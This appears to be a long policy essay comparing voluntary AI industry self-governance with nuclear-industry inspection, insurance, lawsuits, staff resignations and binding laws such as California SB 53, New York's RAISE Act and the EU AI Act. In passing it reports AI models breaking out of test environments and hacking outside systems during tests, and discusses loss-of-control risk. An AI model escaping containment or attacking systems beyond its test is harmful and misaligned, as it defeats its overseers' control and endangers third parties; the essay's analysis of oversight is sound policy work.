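Outside inspection of AI companies is growing, but it is much less thorough than INPO's. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 only through an API, while an INPO team of 20 spends two weeks inside a nuclear plant. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are closer to INPO's approach, and the auditors promised under the White House accord could be too if the companies give them enough access.

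In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. It proposes several levels of assurance, from a brief check with limited access to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help customers and governments tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which they cannot do from an announcement that a company "has an auditor".

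Auditors also need to test whether safety measures work. GAO reports that the system supplying water to the steam generators failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, although a special NRC team had inspected the plant's management controls in 1984. The NRC then began inspecting the safety equipment itself. An AI auditor who checks only that a company followed its procedures could similarly miss faulty safeguards, so audits should include attempts to break the safeguards and the containment.

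Peer inspection would be harder to copy. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility lost little by letting another's engineers inspect its plants. If OpenAI let Anthropic's engineers study how it trains models, it would give valuable secrets to a competitor. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but few have experience running a frontier company.

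### A cost for failing

Nothing in AI yet does what the nuclear insurer does. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, using standard wording from a company called Verisk. An exclusion may make a business more cautious about using AI, but it removes the insurer's reason to inspect anything. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to INPO's arrangement by auditing AI agents against a safety standard and offering insurance for those that pass. Such policies mainly concern ordinary business losses, such as losses from an agent giving a customer false information, rather than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

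The nuclear insurer mostly covered damage to its members' own property. A similar policy for AI developers might cover the cost of a model breaking out of a test environment, with lower premiums for companies whose containment had passed an inspection. Insurers would find a rare catastrophe much harder to price, because they have no past claims on which to base premiums.

People can also sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. Cases like this give developers a reason to fix harms that are common enough to be traced back to them. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 billion.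 If the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, it can expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

Buyers could demand more safeguards from AI developers, as federal research funders did from DNA suppliers. However, two of the clearest demands so far would weaken safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's model, and some businesses want developers to keep no records of their requests. A large customer will insist on safety when a failure would hurt it, but it has much less reason to pay to protect everyone else.

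Breaking a promise also costs little. xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, and the main consequence was criticism.

### Pressure from staff

Employees have more influence in AI than in most industries because they know what the company is doing and are hard to replace. Some used that influence in autumn 2026 by leaving. According to the Center for AI Safety, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

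Resignations attract attention, but they remove the people most likely to object to the next decision. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in effect judging that they could do more good outside.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

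OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

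The researchers gave a different account in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

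Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee who works with an outside evaluator has to share some of them, so the two can sincerely disagree about what was allowed. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly without the details. Even if it did, employees who are unsure why their colleagues lost their jobs may tell evaluators less, which would weaken self-governance. Written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator would reduce this risk, especially if someone other than the employee's managers settled disputes.

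### The threat of law

Voluntary oversight has failed badly when no regulator backed it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The National Commission concluded that self-policing can usefully supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

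AI developers know that the US government can act against them, because it took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. But they lack a regulator like the NRC, with published standards, permanent inspectors and a right to enter sites. Nuclear operators could work out which faults would lead to a shutdown and fix them first, whereas AI developers have to guess what would lead the government to act.

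### Where the comparison breaks down

Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, which makes it easier for them to monitor and put pressure on one another. But INPO included every American nuclear operator, and nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence. Many AI developers are outside the White House accord, and any of them can release a model that people use everywhere, just as a DNA supplier that doesn't screen can fill orders that other suppliers would refuse.

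AI also changes much faster than nuclear power did. American reactors used a small number of well-understood designs at fixed sites, so an inspection every two years made sense, and a lesson from one plant usually applied to others. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. An inspector on INPO's schedule would have seen only one of them, and some of the findings would have been out of date by the next visit.

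It is also hard to measure whether self-governance works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent measure of how dangerous a company's conduct is. Counts of break-ins and other incidents might become one if every developer reported them in the same way.

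The chemical and nuclear industries each began governing themselves after a disaster showed what could go wrong. The AI break-ins of 2026 may be a milder warning, and companies responded to them with pauses and tighter containment. But companies can learn from them only about failures of the same kind. If the first serious loss of control or AI-assisted biological attack were much larger than anything before it, companies might not get the chance to learn from it as the nuclear operators did.

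## Would binding law do better?

A law can require precautions before a disaster happens, and it applies to companies that would never take them voluntarily. How much it adds depends on what it requires, and legislators have so far borrowed heavily from the companies' own practices.

### Laws built on company frameworks

California first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have placed duties on developers, compute providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it, but many companies objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine bills, laws and voluntary frameworks, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law.

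The three state laws in the table all require developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

| Law | When it applies | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or sooner for the most severe | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it had one |
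| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Optional, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Required | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Deadline depends on severity, under the code of practice | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |

Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them. Illinois kept them, which made SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

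The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than American laws do. The American laws mostly define a catastrophe by more than 50 or 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. The EU's code of practice binds only the companies that sign it, but a company that refuses still has to meet the duties in the AI Act.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation. Gallagher compares the SB 53 fine with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Paying the fine could be cheaper than delaying a valuable launch by even a day to comply. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according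 to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

No fine under SB 53 has been well documented so far, although one dispute might have tested the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a month after SB 53 took effect, and critics say the release violated the company's safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

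European enforcement may come sooner. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their models hacked outside systems during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the broadest of the four laws does not cover the testing stage, when the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened.

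The state laws may not last. In December 2025 a presidential order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher points out that the White House proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. According to the Hoover Institution, even the June 2026 order on voluntary testing was a weaker version of a draft Trump had withdrawn.

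### The case for lighter tools

Few of the best-known sceptics oppose all regulation. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI and now works for OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. These writers oppose laws that prescribe precautions or make companies ask permission.

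Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the big danger was locking in a poor arrangement. California's compute threshold shows how quickly this can happen, since GPT-5 probably fell below it. Some of the best evidence comes from Amodei, who supports binding law. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic revised its safety policy five times in 2026, faster than any legislature could, but the same flexibility let it remove its promise to pause.

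Delay also costs companies money. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a frontier model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day government review uses up a quarter of it. Ball adds that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the government had first withdrawn Claude Fable 5 and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, which in practice turned the voluntary testing programme into a licensing regime. These costs are real, but they also explain why a company is unlikely to accept a long review voluntarily.

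The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers self-regulation that the public can read. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the companies' agreement with the White House a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Londoño was harsher about the government's unpublished testing framework, objecting in *Cato’s Londoño* that officials had overlooked its purpose.

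Strict rules can also entrench large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.025% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 10% for one earning $50 million. New York avoids most of this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it will miss a small company with a dangerous model. Companies might also move research abroad, though this would help them less against a law tied to sales, because the EU can restrict a model's access to its market wherever the developer trained it.

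### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that restricting models can work for long. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then API access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

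Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, reward people who find flaws in their systems, and improve the screening of DNA orders. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders have used them well.

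The record of Project Glasswing is less encouraging, because by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Resilience takes money and staff that many defenders lack. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that companies are unlikely to supply them because whoever invests in resilience bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have also neglected the work, since it requires many agencies to cooperate. They have since founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for "serious reforms" to institutions, so their approach would require a great deal from government and little from AI companies.

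Stronger defences also work better against misuse than against loss of control. A hospital with a well-protected network can keep out a criminal using an AI model, and perhaps an escaped model too. But better network security would not stop a developer from training a system it cannot control.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause it, and bypasses the normal process of government. By that standard, the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 was more extraordinary than a licensing law debated and passed by Congress would be. Part of their argument therefore favours legislation over executive orders.

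### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding law argue that competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Gallagher concludes that "a system built on self-authored rules will converge on the weakest rules", and thinks the existing laws have the same weakness. These laws set few minimum standards, provide no independent check that a company followed its framework, and let the company weaken that framework when it becomes inconvenient.

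Amodei used to favour transparency laws alone. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the real risks. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview showed that models could threaten national security. He now wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft:

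- A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government could block a release, or reverse one, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.
- The law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

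These rules would fill several gaps in voluntary tools. xAI could not exempt a model from its own limit, and a company that had signed nothing would face the same tests as Anthropic. But the power to block applies only to release, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Amodei's later proposal to block training as well as release would cover more of that risk.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, because it already pays for many of these precautions and some of its competitors do not. OpenAI has also asked for federal rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that decisions about how society manages frontier risks should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". A company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it, and one that expects regulation has reason to shape it early.

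*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends a more gradual approach, in which disclosure laws make companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. This answers the complaint that governments know too little, if the evidence arrives before the danger does. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens.

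The main sponsors of the three state laws are less confident about the timing. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the frontier developers to immediately negotiate a voluntary framework for pacing development, verified by outsiders, but said it should not replace legislation. The concern that law moves too slowly is therefore shared by sponsors of the strongest American AI safety laws, not just by industry.

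### Anthropic's two documents

SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The voluntary policy still contained the promise to pause at the time, so California could not enforce Anthropic's most important commitment.

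Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It used the voluntary policy to experiment, and it publicly admitted when it finished tests three days late. If the policy had been legally binding, each admission could have led to a fine, and Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to remove precise deadlines. Amodei's experience with fixed requirements also supports putting only well-understood duties into law. Anthropic did not hide the more detailed policy, so critics could still publicly hold the company to it.

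OpenAI also keeps a separate framework for its legal duties. This suggests that the law encourages companies to separate their public promises from what a regulator can enforce, though it doesn't show that they promise less overall. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and blamed competition. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in the compliance document.

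The split matters most for audits. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Illinois will have the same problem from 2028 if its auditors check each company only against its own rules. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

### Licensed private regulators

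Several proposals try to combine public authority with private expertise. Gallagher compares them with American accounting, in which a non-profit board of experts, rather than the companies being audited, writes the standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop the idea furthest. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, while industry standards leave decisions about values to unelected people. In their system, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples and checks a company's AI systems. A regulator could hold licences in several countries. Clark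 works for Anthropic, as the article discloses.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit regulators against outcomes it has chosen. This could work for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to compare regulators' records. It is much harder for biological attacks, because a careless regulator and a careful one could both report zero attacks for years. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge regulators by other evidence, such as how often independent testers get past the safeguards each regulator approves.

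| Proposal | Who judges the company | Must it take part? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | A private regulator that the government licenses | Yes | Companies may look for a lenient regulator |
| Ball's 2025 plan | A private certifier that the government oversees | No | Reckless companies can stay out |
| Great American AI Act | An auditor that CAISI licenses | Yes | The auditor cannot enforce its advice |

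Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make certification optional and reward certified companies with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The protection would not cover loss of control, the government would periodically review the certifiers' licences, and Ball sees the arrangement as transitional (*Liability for misuse of models*). This protection could attract companies that expect many lawsuits, but it would remove one of the few financial penalties they face for weak safeguards. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, calls the proposal strong as long as market incentives drive AI development, but sees limits once governments treat AI as a matter of national security.

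Ball has also argued, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, for regulating large developers instead of individual models or uses (Ball, 2025). According to SmarterX, by June 2026 Ball wanted government-certified auditors to check whether each company follows its own published framework. Those audits would catch companies that break their commitments, but not companies whose commitments are too weak.

The Great American AI Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. Frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate and recommend changes if not. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says this is stronger than the Illinois law, but finds nothing in the text that would force a company to follow the recommendations. A supporter at Fathom, which promotes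 such auditors, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that people now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

A binding law can apply to an American developer that refuses to sign voluntary commitments, even if that developer plans to publish its model's weights. But the law has to apply before publication, since a fine would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

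Foreign developers are much harder to regulate. American law has little direct power over a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights from China, and blocking downloads in the United States would not stop an attacker elsewhere. The EU can restrict sales of a foreign company's service, but a developer can offer free downloads without a sales office there. Governments have more control over the cloud companies that run the largest models and the websites that host them.

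Compute thresholds also leave a gap, because a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 fell below both California's and the EU's. The EU's law is more adaptable here, since the EU can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. Even so, Chinese developers' policies and the Chinese government's decisions will probably do more than either law to determine which Chinese weights become public. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

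This limitation weakens laws against misuse more than it weakens laws against loss of control. An attacker can switch to a foreign model that is a few months behind. But if the greatest danger comes from the most advanced systems inside American laboratories, American law can reach the companies that build them.

### What the two sides disagree about

Most people on both sides would accept disclosure, and Kapoor and Narayanan also list auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. The two sides disagree about who should decide whether a company's precautions are good enough, and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop it when they are not.

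The answer depends partly on how reliable safety tests are. A government can fairly block a model only if competent testers who examine it reach roughly the same verdict. If they often disagree, officials will have wide discretion, and the confusion over Fable 5 shows how badly that can go. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026 could provide early evidence, especially if two of them assess the same model separately and publish their conclusions.

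How much a binding law would help also depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. With a lag of four to seven months, a law that holds back a dangerous capability gives defenders some time, after which they have to rely on resilience. Restriction would be far more useful if better defences against distillation stretched the lag to two years, but Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting releases would be very strong if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

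People also expect different kinds of disaster. Those who think harms will start small and grow can reasonably wait, learn from incidents and then legislate, while those who fear that the first serious failure could be irreversible will accept a clumsy law now. Incident reports could help settle this if every developer had to file them, because a steady rise in minor failures would support the gradual view. A long period with few reports would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the models are safe or that the warning signs are missing.
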